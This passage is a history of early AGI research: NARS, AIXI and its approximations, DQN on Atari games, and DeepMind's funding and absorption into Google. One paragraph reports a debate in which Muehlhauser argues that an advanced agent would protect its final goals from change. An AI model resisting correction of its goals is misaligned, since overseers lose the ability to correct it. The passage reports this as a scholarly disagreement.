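Wang assumes that a mind never has enough knowledge or time. In the *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* (Muehlhauser and Wang, 2012), an exchange with the head of a nonprofit that studied AGI safety, he defined intelligence as the ability to adapt to the environment under these conditions. A driver who sees a ball roll into the road, for example, has about a second to react. She can't go through everything she knows about balls and children, and some of it may be wrong, so she acts on what comes to mind first. A bigger computer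 would have the same problem, because new questions can always arrive faster than it can answer the old ones.

Ordinary logic begins with axioms, which no later evidence can overturn. NARS treats no statement about the world that way, hence "non-axiomatic". Each statement has two numbers, a frequency f and a confidence c:

f = w⁺ / w

c = w / (w + k)

Here w is the amount of evidence about the statement, w⁺ is the part that supports it, and k is a constant, usually 1. Suppose the system has observed four birds and three of them flew. The statement "birds fly" then has f = 3/4 = 0.75 and c = 4/5 = 0.8. After 10,000 birds, of which 7,500 flew, the frequency would still be 0.75, but the confidence would be 0.9999.

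With k = 1, the confidence shows how far one more case could move the frequency. A fifth bird would bring the frequency to 3/5 if it stayed on the ground and to 4/5 if it flew, a gap of 0.2, which equals 1 − c. Confidence can approach 1 but never reaches it.

The system can also combine statements. For a deduction from two premises, Wang's logic uses these rules:

f = f₁ × f₂

c = f₁ × f₂ × c₁ × c₂

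NARS can deduce "Pip flies" from "birds fly" (0.75, 0.8) and "Pip is a bird" (1, 0.9). The conclusion has a frequency of 0.75 and a confidence of 0.75 × 1 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.54. By the formula for c, that confidence corresponds to slightly more evidence than one direct observation. If the system then sees Pip fail to fly four times, it pools the evidence, and the frequency falls to 0.17 while the confidence rises to 0.84. Confidence falls quickly over long chains of reasoning. After three deductions in a row from premises that all have f = c = 0.9, it is about 0.25.

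These rules deal with the shortage of knowledge. To deal with the shortage of time, NARS gives tasks and beliefs different priorities, works on the urgent ones more often, and reports the best answer it has found so far. OpenCog's attention component did a similar job. But Goertzel combined several unlike processes, while Wang extends a single logic in four stages, adjusting the memory and control each time. One person can keep such a program running at every stage, which suits a professor who also teaches. Wang acknowledges the risk that the core technique may not be versatile enough to extend through all four stages.

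Because of this assumption, he also doubted that anyone could guarantee a safe AGI. He told Muehlhauser that an adaptive system's goals change with its experience, and that even a system with good goals can do damage because it lacks knowledge. He expected safety to come mainly from educating the system. Muehlhauser replied that an advanced agent would have reason to protect its final goals from change, and they did not resolve the disagreement.

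### An ideal agent with unlimited computing power

Hutter began at the other end. He set aside every limit on computing power and worked out what the best possible agent would do.

The agent acts in cycles. It takes an action, then receives an observation and a reward, which is just a number. It does not know what kind of world it is in, only that some computer program could produce the observations and rewards. AIXI considers every program that fits its whole history and gives each one a weight that halves with every extra bit of length. It then takes the action with the highest expected reward, receives a new observation and starts again. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, give the formula. With the range of each operation in curly brackets, the action at time t is:

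arg max{aₜ} Σ{oₜrₜ} … max{aₜ₊ₘ} Σ{oₜ₊ₘrₜ₊ₘ} (rₜ + … + rₜ₊ₘ) × Σ{q} 2^(−ℓ(q))

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The length of program q in bits is ℓ(q). The last sum includes only programs that, given the agent's actions, print exactly the past observations and rewards followed by one possible future. The round brackets add up the rewards over the m steps of that future. The alternating sums and maximums average over what the world might do and choose the best action at each step. "Arg max" means the answer is the action itself.

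Suppose that only two programs fit the history, one 10 bits long and the other 12. Their weights are 1/1,024 and 1/4,096, so AIXI gives the first a probability of 80 per cent and the second 20 per cent. Under the first program, the left door gives a reward of 1 and the right door nothing. Under the second, the right door gives 10 and the left nothing. The expected reward is 0.8 for the left door and 2 for the right, so AIXI opens the right door even though it is probably empty.

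If the shortest program for the real world is K bits long, the expected total of AIXI's squared prediction errors is at most about 0.693 × K, however long AIXI runs. For a world of 1,000 bits, the limit is about 693 over an unlimited lifetime, so the errors must shrink towards zero. This guarantee covers only the actions AIXI takes, not what would have happened if it had done something else.

No computer can run AIXI. To find the programs that fit the history, it would have to run every possible program, and some never finish. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify these in advance. Extra computing time improves an approximation, but nobody can tell how close it is. Hutter also described a limited version, AIXItl, that considers only programs up to a certain length and running time. A computer could run it in principle, but it is hardly more practical. About 10³⁰ programs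 are 100 bits long, the length of a dozen typed characters. A machine that tested a billion billion of them per second would need 40,000 years to choose one action.

Wang told Muehlhauser that by his definition AIXI "is not intelligent", because it never runs short of anything. Muehlhauser preferred to define intelligence as using resources efficiently to achieve goals, which he thought covered both AIXI and NARS. Wang answered that such a broad definition allows few conclusions about any particular system. The dispute is partly about a word, but it affects how a programmer works. A programmer who follows Wang has to decide from the start what the program should do when time runs out, while one who follows Hutter starts with the ideal and looks for an approximation that needs less computation. The ideal does not determine which approximation to choose.

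### The Legg-Hutter measure

Hutter's first doctoral student was Shane Legg, who had suggested the name "artificial general intelligence" to Goertzel. In *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007), they turned the theory into a definition of intelligence:

Υ(π) = Σ{μ} 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The agent is π, and μ stands for each computable environment in turn. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1, and K is the length of the shortest program that produces the environment. An agent that collects a lot of reward in many environments gets a high score, and simple environments count for more. If there were just two environments, with shortest programs of 3 and 5 bits, their weights would be 1/8 and 1/32. An agent with rewards of 0.8 in the first and 0 in the second would score 0.1, slightly more than an agent with rewards of 0.5 and 1, which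 would score about 0.094.

This deals with one of Goertzel's objections to testing on many tasks, that somebody must decide how much each task counts. Legg and Hutter took the weights from Occam's razor, which prefers the simplest explanation that fits. But K depends on the programming language, so someone still has to choose the language. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The objection is a strong one, because a short program is no evidence that an environment matters to anyone.

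Like AIXI, the exact score is uncomputable. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, wrote that without a more precise definition of intelligence, researchers would lack reliable ways to measure progress. They built a prototype test that generated short programs at random, used each as a small environment, and averaged the rewards an agent earned. A test like this can rank simple learning programs on an ordinary computer. It offered little to a funder who wanted to know whether a system was getting closer to doing a person's job, because random short programs don't resemble jobs.

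### Eight small games and Pac-Man

Until 2009 it was unclear whether AIXI could lead to a working program. Joel Veness, Kee Siong Ng, Hutter, William Uther and David Silver then wrote one by replacing the two parts of AIXI that were impossible to run.

The first replacement was for planning. In a maze with four possible moves and 16 possible observations, there are about 280 trillion sequences of moves and observations eight steps long. Their program used a method called Monte Carlo tree search. While learning, it sampled 500 possible futures before each move, taking more samples for moves that had looked good so far.

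For learning, they replaced the set of all programs with a much smaller set of models that predict the next bit from the most recent bits of the history. A method called context tree weighting combines these models efficiently and, like AIXI, gives simpler ones more weight. In the maze, the models could use the last 96 bits, or between eight and nine moves.

The team did not give the program the rules of any game. At first it learned mostly by trying random actions. The team then turned off random exploration and measured its average reward over 5,000 cycles. These results are from runs with enough experience and search for near-optimal play.

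| Game | Main difficulty | Cycles of experience | Search time per cycle | Average reward per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional maze | All four squares look the same | 5,000 | 0.1 s | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | Some squares look alike | 2,500 | 0.5 s | 1.28 |
| Tiger | Listening reveals the tiger's door only 85% of the time | 25,000 | 10.6 s | 1.12 |
| Extended tiger | The agent must listen while seated, then stand up to open a door | 50,000 | 12.6 s | 3.97 |
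| 4 × 4 grid | All 16 squares look the same | 25,000 | 0.3 s | 0.24 |
| Tic-tac-toe | There are many possible positions | 500,000 | 4.1 s | 0.60 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | The opponent always repeats rock after winning with it | 10,000 | 2.5 s | 0.25 |
| Kuhn poker | The opponent plays a theoretically optimal strategy | 5,000,000 | 0.1 s | 0.06 |

The program matched or beat two older general learning programs, U-Tree and Active-LZ, wherever the team could compare them. In Kuhn poker, a three-card game, it reached the best possible average score of 1/18, or about 0.056. But this took five million cycles, while a person can learn the rules in a minute. In tic-tac-toe, its opponent moved at random. The team also set the program's memory length and planning horizon separately for each game, so people did some of the adapting.

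When Veness and colleagues replaced the tree search with a much cruder method that did not build a tree, the results on most of the games barely changed. Only the score on extended tiger fell sharply, from 3.97 to −0.97, because an agent in that game gains nothing by standing up unless it has listened first. The team thought that their games were modest and that learning an accurate model mattered more in them than planning several steps ahead.

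Pac-Man, with about 10⁶⁰ possible states, was a harder test. The program had to navigate a 17 × 17 maze without a map, sensing only nearby walls, ghosts in its line of sight, and food that was close or in view. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, and it kept improving with more experience and search. It never learned to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill, when they are harmless, and it sometimes behaved erratically in long empty corridors.

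All this ran on a workstation with eight processor cores and 24 gigabytes of memory, which a university department could afford. The researchers wrote that it would be unrealistic to expect the program to handle real images or sound, because its models could look back only a limited number of bits. More computing power alone would not have removed that limit. The program needed a richer set of models, which mainstream machine learning would soon provide with large neural networks.

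### Jobs, journals and grants

Hutter wrote a study guide for future AGI researchers in 2007. In *Required Skills and Responsibilities for various AGI Job Roles*, he recalls that people then regarded AGI as science fiction and that only "crazy" people dared to work on it. Recommending reading was easy because his own book was essentially the only one on the mathematical foundations. A doctorate on AIXI involved proving many theorems, and graduates had almost nowhere to apply for a job in AGI.

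This changed in 2010, when Legg co-founded DeepMind. Most of Hutter's later students went to work there. Hutter calls DeepMind the first AGI company, although Webmind preceded it by about a decade. He adds that even "conservative academia" has since come to terms with AGI.

Wang's career shows what the older conditions were like. His *Curriculum Vitae* lists jobs at four companies between 1996 and 2001, seven years at Temple as a visiting assistant professor, and a post as associate professor on the teaching track from 2008. *Pei Wang*, a profile by Digital Futures, the Stockholm research centre where he spent the autumn of 2022, confirms that this post is outside the tenure track. Such a job pays for teaching and leaves the holder free to choose his research topic, but it does not come with a team.

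Before there was an AGI community, Wang published in mainstream venues, including the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2004. Of the 40 conference and workshop papers he lists from 2008 on, 24 appeared in the proceedings of the AGI conferences. He explains that AGI researchers organised their own meetings because mainstream AI did not accept their view of intelligence as a single whole. These meetings gave NARS an audience that understood it, but probably did little to impress the wider field, which supplied most grant reviewers.

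The AIXI group had an easier time with publication. It supported its program with proofs and scores on known test problems, both of which an ordinary reviewer could check, and the full paper appeared in the mainstream *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*. The group also had institutional support beyond university salaries. Veness, Hutter and Uther all had posts at National ICT Australia, a publicly funded research centre. *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2010), a shorter account of the work, lists Ng's affiliations as the Australian National University and Medicare Australia, the agency that ran the country's public health insurance.

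### What each programme had produced by 2026

NARS exists as a theory and as a working program. Wang published a second edition of his book *Non-Axiomatic Logic* in 2025 and a new book in Chinese, *Intelligence Theory*, in 2026. Patrick Hammer, Tony Lofthouse and Wang described OpenNARS, an open-source version that other researchers could use, in 2016.

Wang and colleagues have since published papers on using NARS for general fault diagnosis (2019), for detecting unusual events in a "smart city" (2020), and for warning drivers of collisions (2022). The collision system combines neural networks, which are good at recognising objects, with NARS, a symbolic system that can reason about those objects from few examples. These papers show that people outside Temple found uses for NARS, but not that any city or car maker relies on it.

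AIXI has become a branch of theory, and researchers have corrected some of the early claims about it. In 2009 Veness and colleagues wrote that AIXI would quickly learn an accurate model of its world and then act optimally. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) reviews later results, some of them by Hutter, that contradict this as a general claim. AIXI's starting weights depend on the choice of programming language, and a bad choice can stop it from ever acting well. If the weights make AIXI nearly certain that every button except the first leads to zero reward forever, it will keep pressing the first button. It will predict that button's effects very well but never find out that the others were safe. Researchers can fix this by making the agent explore more.

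In *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026), Kim and Lee proved that an agent can do without a model of the world. Their agent, AIQI, predicts the total future reward of each action, usually takes the action with the highest prediction, and occasionally takes a random one. It eventually comes within any chosen margin of the best possible performance, provided that one of the predictors it starts with is correct. AIXI cannot do this for margins smaller than a quarter of the reward scale. The result brings the theory closer to practical reinforcement learning, which mostly works without a world model. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI by replacing its reward signal with more general goals.

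The theory is also used at a large company, Google DeepMind. Hutter and Legg co-wrote its report on what might follow human-level AI, *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), which places Hutter's ideal agent at the far end of a scale of machine intelligence. But the report's discussion of how fast real systems might move along that scale relies on the growth of computing power, including hardware spending, which has risen about 2.5-fold a year.

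### Did scarce money produce the theory?

The dates suggest that Wang and Hutter didn't choose theory and small prototypes just because they couldn't afford anything else. Wang wrote his master's thesis on reasoning with uncertainty in 1986, long before he could have known how little money the AGI community would have. He then held senior posts at Webmind while it had one of the largest AGI teams anywhere, and still returned to a single logic that one person could develop. Hutter now has a post at Google DeepMind and still writes about universal agents.

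Goertzel was short of money for most of the decade but kept trying to build a large system, which is further evidence against a simple link between a lack of money and a focus on theory.

Money mattered more to the people around Hutter. Veness and colleagues ended their 2009 paper with a list of engineering work to be done, including richer models and a version that would run on many processors. Legg chose to raise venture capital and build systems, and Silver later joined him. A well-funded company would not have drawn them so strongly if they had been theorists by temperament, so their prototype was probably small because a university could not afford a larger one.

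So the shortage of money seems to have mainly affected which kinds of research could continue. Researchers who liked proofs, or a logic that ran on a desktop computer, could carry on for decades on a salary, while those who wanted to build a large engineered system had to find a funder or give up. This conclusion is tentative because there are only a handful of careers to compare. If it is right, the work that survived in universities is a poor guide to what AGI researchers as a whole would have liked to build.

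Having little money limited NARS too. *Exploring Artificial General Intelligence with Professor Pei Wang* (Temple University, 2025) recommends the system to students partly because it needs neither massive datasets nor extraordinary computing power. That helps a student with a laptop, but Wang's central claim is about minds that always have more to do than they can manage, and a small program working on a small problem tests it only weakly. A strong test would give NARS years of varied experience and far more questions than it could answer, which would cost much more than one professor's salary.

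## DeepMind, 2010 to 2019: from venture capital to ownership by Google

Shane Legg started DeepMind in London in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. They had no product to sell. Over the next three years they raised about £42 million from private investors, and in January 2014 they sold the company to Google.

Hassabis, who led DeepMind, was 34. He had been a chess prodigy, had programmed the hit video game *Theme Park* as a teenager, and had run his own games studio, Elixir, until he closed it in 2005. He then took a doctorate in neuroscience at University College London, where he met Legg. Suleyman was a friend from his school days.

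### The talk and the first cheque

In August 2010 Hassabis spoke at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco, a conference for people who expected AGI to arrive and then rapidly improve itself. Hodson describes Hassabis's argument in *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 article for The Economist's magazine *1843*. Hassabis rejected two existing routes to AGI. Some researchers had written out the rules of thought by hand, but they had not got the results they wanted, and he thought the mind was too subtle for that method. Others copied the brain's wiring, which he compared to trying to understand Microsoft Excel by examining a computer's transistors. He proposed to borrow the brain's general methods instead, such as the way it seems to replay experiences during sleep and draw general lessons from them.

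Hassabis also privately wanted to meet Peter Thiel, the billionaire investor who paid for the summit, and had spent a year trying to get an invitation. According to Millicosm's *Book Review*, Legg knew Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AGI, and Yudkowsky made the introduction. Hassabis knew that Thiel loved chess, so he talked about the bishop and the knight, which have the same value but very different strengths. Thiel agreed to meet the founders the next day, Business Insider reported.

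Thiel needed little persuading about AGI. In 2009 he had told the same conference that his biggest fear was that the Singularity would take too long, because the world needed new technology to avoid economic decline. He also liked investments that most other people rejected, such as this one. A prominent AI researcher had told Hassabis that his idea was "just nonsense". But Thiel was worried that the company was in London. By Hassabis's account, he had never invested outside the United States, and he wanted the company to move to Silicon Valley, but Hassabis talked him out of it.

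Most accounts of DeepMind's first funding round are consistent, although they give different figures. *Investor relations is shaping the future*, a Blockworks newsletter article, puts the investment by Thiel's firm, Founders Fund, at $2.3 million in December 2010, in return for nearly half of DeepMind. The article retells part of *The Infinity Machine*, Mallaby's (2026) biography of Hassabis, which draws on more than thirty hours of conversation with him. Hodson wrote that DeepMind raised £2 million, of which Thiel contributed £1.4 million. A pound bought about $1.60 that winter, making Thiel's contribution about $2.24 million, so the two figures almost certainly describe the same investment, and the £2 million was the whole round.

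If $2.3 million bought 48 per cent, the company was worth about $4.8 million including Thiel's money, which is probably a little low. At the same price, the other £600,000 would have bought a further 20 per cent, leaving the founders with about 32 per cent. But they still had 31 per cent when Google bought the company, according to the share register figures in Pulse's *Peter Thiel's fund owned more shares than DeepMind's cofounders*, even though DeepMind had by then sold new shares in two much larger rounds. Either Thiel got nearer 40 per cent or the smaller investors paid more for each share. A valuation of $5 million to $6 million seems about right.

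The whole round came to roughly $3.2 million, which wouldn't have paid for one year of the plan Goertzel published that October. But Hassabis, unlike Goertzel, had found an investor who already believed in AGI, and could ask for the rest of the money later, when he had something to show. *Two great recent startup stories* (2025), which reconstructs the list of shareholders, dates the first round to February 2011 and gives £15 million for a second round the following winter and £25 million for a third in 2013. Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype, commented under *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel* that his fund had joined only the second and third rounds and ended up with a stake of about 1 per cent.

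Even so, the founders could not be choosy about investors. One early investor, David Gammon, would not commit until they had pitched the company to his wife and three sons at home. Gammon told Hassabis that the youngest, who was in middle school, had to understand the pitch. The family voted to invest. Hassabis later complained to Mallaby about having to do this, saying he was "a serious scientist".

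### Why games

Hodson reports that Hassabis sketched a business in which DeepMind would design games and spend the proceeds on research. *Theme Park* had sold 15 million copies, so the idea was not absurd. But Elixir had worked for years on one very ambitious political simulation, released a cut-down version to lukewarm reviews, and later folded. A games business would also have been a very large application project, with most of the staff working to make a game that customers found entertaining.

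DeepMind put games to better use by having its programs learn to play them. By 2013 it was concentrating on games for the Atari 2600, a home console of the late 1970s and 1980s. These games suited the research because each is a small, closed world with a picture as input and a score as feedback, and a program can play thousands of times without breaking anything. They also suited fundraising because many of the investors Hassabis wanted had grown up with Atari and could see at a glance whether a program was playing well.

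This partly solved the partial-progress problem. If one method learns both Breakout and the driving game Enduro, an investor has some evidence of generality long before an AGI exists. Readers had suggested this kind of varied-tasks test to Goertzel and Wigmore, and game designers had created the tasks years earlier, independently of DeepMind. Joel Veness, who had led the work on the AIXI program, helped create the software that let researchers run Atari games as tests.

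### How the Atari program learned

Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) described the system, which they called a deep Q-network (DQN), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. It received the screen, the changes in score, a signal when a game ended, and a list of the moves it could make, but not the rules.

The program first simplified the screen image, which was 210 × 160 pixels in up to 128 colours. It turned the image grey, shrank it and cropped it to an 84 × 84 pixel square that held most of the playing area. It then stacked the last four of these images, because a single image of a ball does not show which way the ball is moving.

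These 28,224 numbers went into a neural network. The first layer passed 16 small filters over the pictures, each of which could be trained to detect a simple pattern such as an edge. The second layer applied 32 filters to the results of the first. A third layer of 256 units combined the second layer's results, and the last layer produced one number for each possible move, of which there were between 4 and 18 depending on the game.

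Each number was an estimate of the total future reward if the program made that move and played well afterwards. Later rewards counted for less, which is the discounting that investors also apply to distant profits. To learn, the program compared its estimate with a slightly better informed one, made a step later:

target = r + γ × max{a′} Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward the move brought, s′ is the new situation, Q(s′, a′) is the estimated value of making move a′ there, and γ is the discount per step. Suppose the program estimated the value of a move in Breakout at 4. It makes the move, the ball breaks a brick for a reward of 1, and the best move in the new situation has an estimated value of 5. With a discount of 0.9, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5. The first estimate was 1.5 too low, so the program adjusts the network's weights slightly to bring the estimate closer to 5.5. Over millions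 of such corrections, the estimated values of earlier moves come to reflect the later rewards they led to.

The weakness of this method is that the target is partly a guess by the same network. Earlier researchers had shown that the guesses could grow without limit, and most of the field had switched to simpler formulas with better guarantees. Mnih and colleagues relied heavily on experience replay, a technique Long-Ji Lin had used with robots in 1993. The program stored its last million experiences, each made up of a situation, a move, a reward and the next situation. At every step it learned from 32 of them chosen at random.

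Replay let the program learn from random draws of past experience instead of from successive screens, which are nearly identical and would teach it the same lesson repeatedly. The program could also use one experience many times. If it started to favour moving left, its training would not narrow to the left side of the screen, because the memory still held older games. Replay clearly resembles what the sleeping brain does in Hassabis's talk, although Lin's work shows that an engineer could arrive at it without brain scans.

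The program learned by trial and error, and at first all its moves were random. The share of random moves fell to one in ten over the first million frames and stayed there for the remaining nine million frames of training. The team counted every gain in score as 1 and every loss as −1 so that the same settings would work in games with very different scoring, but this meant the program could not tell a large gain from a small one.

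### What it could and could not play

Mnih and colleagues tested the method on seven games. The human score is the median an expert player achieved after playing each game for about two hours.

| Game | Random moves | Best earlier learning program | DQN | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.2 | 6 | 168 | 31 |
| Enduro | 0 | 159 | 470 | 368 |
| Pong | −20.4 | −17 | 20 | −3 |
| Beam Rider | 354 | 1,743 | 4,092 | 7,456 |
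| Space Invaders | 179 | 271 | 581 | 3,690 |
| Q*bert | 157 | 960 | 1,952 | 18,900 |
| Seaquest | 110 | 723 | 1,705 | 28,010 |

DQN beat the human on the first three games and the earlier learning programs on all seven. But the paper claims the best result on only six, because a program that evolved a separate strategy for each game had once scored 1,720 on Space Invaders, against 1,075 for DQN's best single game. The other program used a hand-written detector to locate objects.

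The program scored below the human expert on the other four games. The team described the program's performance on Beam Rider as close to human, though it reached only 55 per cent of the expert's score. On Seaquest it reached 6 per cent. Mnih and colleagues thought that Q*bert, Seaquest and Space Invaders were harder because they require a strategy that extends over a long time.

The program was general to a limited extent. DeepMind used the same network design and settings for every game, except that in Space Invaders the program looked at every third frame instead of every fourth, because the lasers were invisible at the longer interval. The AIXI group, by contrast, had set its program's memory and planning horizon separately for each game. But DeepMind trained a new network for each game, and one that had mastered Breakout could not play Pong without new training. Hodson pointed out that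 the network would fail even at Breakout if the bat were moved slightly higher on the screen, unless it could train again. He also noted that real-life tasks seldom come with a running score.

This method could learn many narrow skills, but nobody yet knew how far it could be extended. By 2020, according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), researchers had extended it to succeed on 57 Atari games by adding a controller that managed the learning in each one.

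### Why Thiel stopped and Hassabis sold

Thiel lost interest before these results appeared. *Book review*, a LessWrong post about Mallaby's biography, says that by late 2012 he had decided against investing more because DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream. The reviewer finds "too mainstream" a bizarre complaint for 2012. AGI was hardly a popular investment then, but that autumn AlexNet, a neural network from Geoffrey Hinton's laboratory in Toronto, had beaten all its rivals at recognising images, and large companies had begun to compete for people who could build such networks. Thiel had bought his shares cheaply when few others wanted them, and an investor with that approach has less reason to buy once others do.

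Founders Fund dropped a promised $10 million from the third round when the round was nearly complete. DeepMind came close to being unable to pay its staff, but Hassabis found a replacement at the last moment. Blockworks gives the target for this round as $65 million, while the shareholder records show only £25 million, or about $39 million. All three rounds come to about $66 million, so the $65 million figure may be a running total.

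Hodson, however, wrote that DeepMind had plenty of cash and did not need to sell. Both accounts could be right about different months, because the £25 million would have replenished DeepMind's cash soon after the scare. But the company still had to keep raising money. Salaries for neural network researchers were rising, and Hassabis was spending about half his time looking for money in California. He told Mallaby, "I felt my brain was atrophying."

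Google had already written to Hassabis. Elon Musk, who owned about 3 per cent of DeepMind, had boasted about the company to Larry Page, one of Google's founders, and Page had a colleague get in touch. Page argued that Hassabis could spend his career building a company like Google or use Google's resources to build AGI. Facebook offered more money, but Hassabis turned it down because Mark Zuckerberg did not seem to think AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. Musk also made a bid, but Google's main attraction was its computing power, and it isn't obvious that Musk could have paid for enough without Thiel.

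Hodson and Pulse put the price at $600 million. The Spectator's *Unravelling the infinite mysteries of physics*, another review of Mallaby's book, gives $650 million, and *Two great recent startup stories* gives £400 million, which was about $660 million at the time. A figure of about $650 million looks more accurate. Hassabis owned 20.9 per cent of the shares and, according to the biography, received $136 million, which is 20.9 per cent of $650 million to the nearest million.

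Founders Fund owned 27 per cent, more than any one founder but less than the three together. Its shares were worth $164 million at the lower price and about $178 million at the higher one. Hodson puts the return for Thiel and other early investors at 5,000 per cent. They got it in about three years, from a company that had no AGI and little or no revenue. Google paid for the team, its methods and the possibility of AGI. The sale was nearly ideal for a venture fund, but it is very little evidence of whether AGI itself would have made money in time, and Google now had to wait for that return.

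### Terms and accounts

Hassabis tried to take Google's money without giving Google full control. DeepMind stayed in London, and Hodson reports that the two companies signed an agreement that would put any AGI under the control of an ethics board that included all three founders. Hassabis and Suleyman later sought full independence. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* reports that they got the investor Reid Hoffman to pledge $1 billion for a spin-out, and that lawyers and bankers pressed Google for three years without success. The ethics arrangement didn't last, and in 2026 Millicosm wrote that no oversight committee existed.

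The accounts show why independence was difficult. In 2015 DeepMind lost £54.3 million, and pay and related costs were £44.3 million. In 2017 it spent £200 million on staff and lost £282 million, almost seven times the total that private investors had put in before the sale.

DeepMind also billed other companies owned by Alphabet, Google's parent, £54 million in 2017. Adding this to the loss suggests costs of about £336 million, of which the bills covered roughly a sixth. These bills are weak evidence of commercial value because Alphabet owned both DeepMind and its customers, and nobody had tested what an outside customer would pay.

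A loss of this size was small for Alphabet, but its chief financial officer, Ruth Porat, had a reputation for cutting expensive projects. Google had paused its internet-provider business when it was clear that a return would take decades. AI researchers wondered privately whether DeepMind would be "Porated".

### Cooling and hospitals

DeepMind's best answer was that it saved Google electricity. In 2016 it announced that its software had cut the energy used to cool Google's data centres by 40 per cent. Cooling is only part of a data centre's electricity use, but Google had an estimated 2.5 million servers, so even a modest saving could be worth a lot. Some insiders told Hodson that the claim was overblown. Google had used algorithms to run its data centres efficiently long before it bought DeepMind, and one employee thought DeepMind mainly wanted publicity. The objection has some merit, because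 the 40 per cent figure doesn't measure how much better DeepMind's software was than the best system Google would otherwise have used.

The health work was a less successful defence. Suleyman set up DeepMind Health in February 2016 to build Streams, a program to warn doctors when a patient was getting worse. DeepMind's fee was to depend on results. By the end of 2017 it had agreements with four large hospitals in Britain's National Health Service. But the information regulator found that one partner hospital had broken the law in handling patient data, and in November 2018 Google announced that it would absorb the division. The hospitals had three days' notice. Suleyman had promised in 2016 that patient data would never be linked with Google's products, and DeepMind had to explain that no contract would move without the hospital's consent.

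Neither project seems to have done much to steer the search for AGI. At OpenCog, by contrast, clients' needs had determined which parts of the system got built. At DeepMind a separate division did the hospital work, while the main research groups continued with games and simulations. Google's money made that separation possible, but in return Google could absorb the side projects whenever it wanted.

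Publicity probably protected DeepMind more than either project did. In 2016 its program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players of the board game Go, as 280 million people watched. Hodson writes that the victory came a decade earlier than experts had predicted. Google also had reason to keep DeepMind's researchers away from Facebook and Apple, and Page, who ran Alphabet until 2019, had wanted an AI company from the start. The accounts don't show these benefits as revenue.

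### Science, scaling and AlphaFold

Google's money let DeepMind follow its founders' preference for scientific research. Hassabis and his colleagues looked down on the work of OpenAI, a newer rival, as brute-force engineering. *Book review* argues that this attitude made DeepMind underestimate scaling (improving a model mainly by giving it more computing power, data and parameters) around 2019 and fall behind for a while.

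This criticism is too broad, because DeepMind had no objection to computing power as such. AlphaGo needed the equivalent of thousands of years of human play, and in January 2019 another DeepMind program beat top players at the strategy game *StarCraft II*, under heavy restrictions. DeepMind seems instead to have undervalued scaling with ordinary text. A language model learns by predicting the next word, so the right answers are already in the text and nobody has to invent a score. This avoids the problem that Hodson's anonymous sources at DeepMind and Google saw in the games programme, which was that the world outside a simulation rarely gives clear rewards. A shortage of funds cannot explain the delay, since DeepMind had the money and could draw on Google's chips and data.

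In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla team trained language models of many sizes on different amounts of text and measured how performance depended on both. The project became one of the standard studies of scaling.

AlphaFold is the strongest case for the science-first approach. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a complicated shape, and biologists wanted to predict the shape from the chain. Their experiments had determined too few shapes for a straightforward program to learn from, but they had recorded the chains of an enormous number of proteins. DeepMind used a clue from evolution. If two distant points on a chain tend to change together across related species, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change at one spoils the fit unless the other changes too. The first version won an international competition in December 2018. The second, in 2020, was far more accurate,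 and Hassabis shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry for the work.

A company that needed revenue from games or hospitals would have struggled to justify spending several years on protein folding. AlphaFold is narrow AI and cannot play Breakout or answer a question about its own results. It showed that a lab pursuing AGI could do great science along the way, as Hassabis had promised, but it was not evidence that the lab was close to AGI. In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (2026), Hassabis draws on AlphaFold to suggest that most stable things in nature have patterns a neural network could learn. Isomorphic Labs, an Alphabet drug-discovery company that he also runs, put the work to commercial use. Fortune (2025) reported that it had raised $600 million and was focusing first on cancer and immune diseases.

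### The turn to products

OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in late 2022 ended much of this freedom. In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI group, and put Hassabis in charge of both. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said the merger was meant to speed up progress, according to The Verge's *Google's big AI push will combine Brain and DeepMind into one team*. Google DeepMind had to produce Gemini, the family of models behind Google's chatbot and many of its other products. In June 2025 Pichai also gave Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer and the second author of the Atari paper, the job of getting AI into products faster. Reuters' *Google names insider Kavukcuoglu to lead AI-powered product development* (2025) reported that he would move from London to California, where Thiel had wanted the whole company to move in 2010.

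On 5 August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind and became its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations and Gemini. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, reported that the next flagship model was months late and that several leading researchers had left, including John Jumper, who shared the Nobel Prize for AlphaFold. According to 凤凰网's *谷歌AI人事地震内幕* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the news site Semafor, nobody forced Hassabis out; he had considered stepping down for at least a year and found little satisfaction in being a technology executive.

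In August, Millicosm blamed Hassabis for spreading DeepMind's effort over weather forecasting, theorem proving and other scientific projects while its rivals concentrated on language models, and predicted a slow slide into irrelevance. Google has since released Gemini 4, which is among the strongest public models. Earlier in the year, Axios had quoted Mallaby on how effectively Google and Hassabis had fought back against OpenAI, so opinion on the subject changes with each release. Hassabis stepped aside twelve years after Thiel's fund took its profit, and told staff that AGI felt "close at hand", as 9to5Google's *Demis Hassabis no longer DeepMind CEO to focus on new AGI role* (2026) reported.

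## Numenta and Vicarious: theories of the brain and the demand for products
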